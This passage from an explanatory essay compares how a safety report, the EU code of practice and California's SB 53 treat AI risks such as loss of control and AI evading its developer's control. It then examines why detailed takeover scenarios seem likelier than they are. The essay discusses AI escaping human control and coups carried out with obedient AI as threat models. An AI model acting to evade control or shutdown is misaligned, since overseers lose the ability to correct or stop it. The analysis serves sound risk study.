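| International AI Safety Report 2026 | Criminal uses, manipulation, cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, unreliable systems, loss of control, effects on jobs, reduced human autonomy |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control |
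| California's SB 53 (2025) | Expert-level help with such weapons, cyberattacks and serious crimes by AI acting without meaningful supervision, AI that evades its developer's or user's control |

The International AI Safety Report reviews the evidence and was written by more than a hundred experts led by computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The European code is a voluntary guide for companies complying with the EU's AI Act, and the table lists the four risks it requires every signatory to assess. SB 53 is a law requiring large AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks.

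All three texts treat loss of control as one danger among several, and none makes superintelligence a condition for it. The European code, for instance, covers people losing the ability to direct, modify or shut down a model, which could happen with a system much less capable than a superintelligence.

But the legal texts leave out some routes that worry specialists. Neither the European list of four risks nor the Californian list includes a small group seizing power with obedient AI. SB 53 also defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage, from a single incident. Like a strict reading of Ord's definition, this excludes harm that builds up over many incidents, however large the total. For example, a company could comply with the law while its products slowly took over the work of an entire civil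 service.

Laws tend to cover what officials can check, so the omissions don't mean that legislators consider those routes implausible. A developer can test whether a model helps with nerve agents, and a court can decide whether an incident killed 50 people, but there is no agreed test for whether a product makes voters less powerful. The lists are therefore better evidence that governments accept several routes than of which ones they consider likely.

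### Why a detailed story seems likelier than it is

Few writers hold that sudden takeover is the only path to AI catastrophe, but many readers come away with that impression, partly because of how people judge stories.

Every detail added to a story makes it less likely. If a scenario has ten steps and each has an 80% chance of happening given the ones before it, the whole scenario has a chance of about 11%. Yet people often feel that added detail makes a story more likely. In a 1983 paper, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described asking two groups of professional forecasters about the coming year. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. The other estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would then suspend relations. The second group's estimates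 were about three times as high, even though the second scenario includes the first. The break in relations was easier to imagine with the invasion as its cause.

A vivid story can also make people forget the alternatives. In a 1978 experiment, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a fault tree of reasons why a car might not start and asked how often each was to blame. Other participants saw a version with several main branches missing. To account for the missing causes, their estimates for "all other problems" should have been about six times as high as the first group's, but they were only about twice as high. Experienced mechanics made a similar mistake. A reader who has seen one detailed scenario for an AI catastrophe, with named systems and a date for each event, will probably underestimate the likelihood of scenarios that nobody has written out.

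Lifland told AXRP that a story made only of the most likely event at each step would be too uneventful. If each month has a 3% chance of some extraordinary event, the best guess for any given month is that nothing extraordinary happens, but the chance of at least one such event over five years is 84%. So a realistic scenario has to include some unlikely events, and critics can then attack it for including them.

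A detailed scenario can be useful even if it is improbable. To write a month-by-month account, writers have to explain who gave the AI access to factories and why nobody objected, steps that a claim such as "AI will escape human control" can leave out. Kokotajlo and colleagues ran about 25 role-playing exercises while working on their story, and they learned something from failing to write a more robust slowdown. Dated predictions also let people see later where the story went wrong, and the prediction about China's AI projects has already proved wrong. Armies plan for particular wars for similar reasons, without believing that any one of them is certain.

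Describing a scenario in this much detail becomes a problem when only one route gets it. Kokotajlo and colleagues offered prizes for the best alternative scenarios, but Lifland was disappointed by how few good ones appeared. A month-by-month account of a coup carried out with obedient AI, or of a government that slowly stops needing its citizens, would expose the weak steps in those stories too. It would also give readers something equally concrete to compare with the OpenBrain story.
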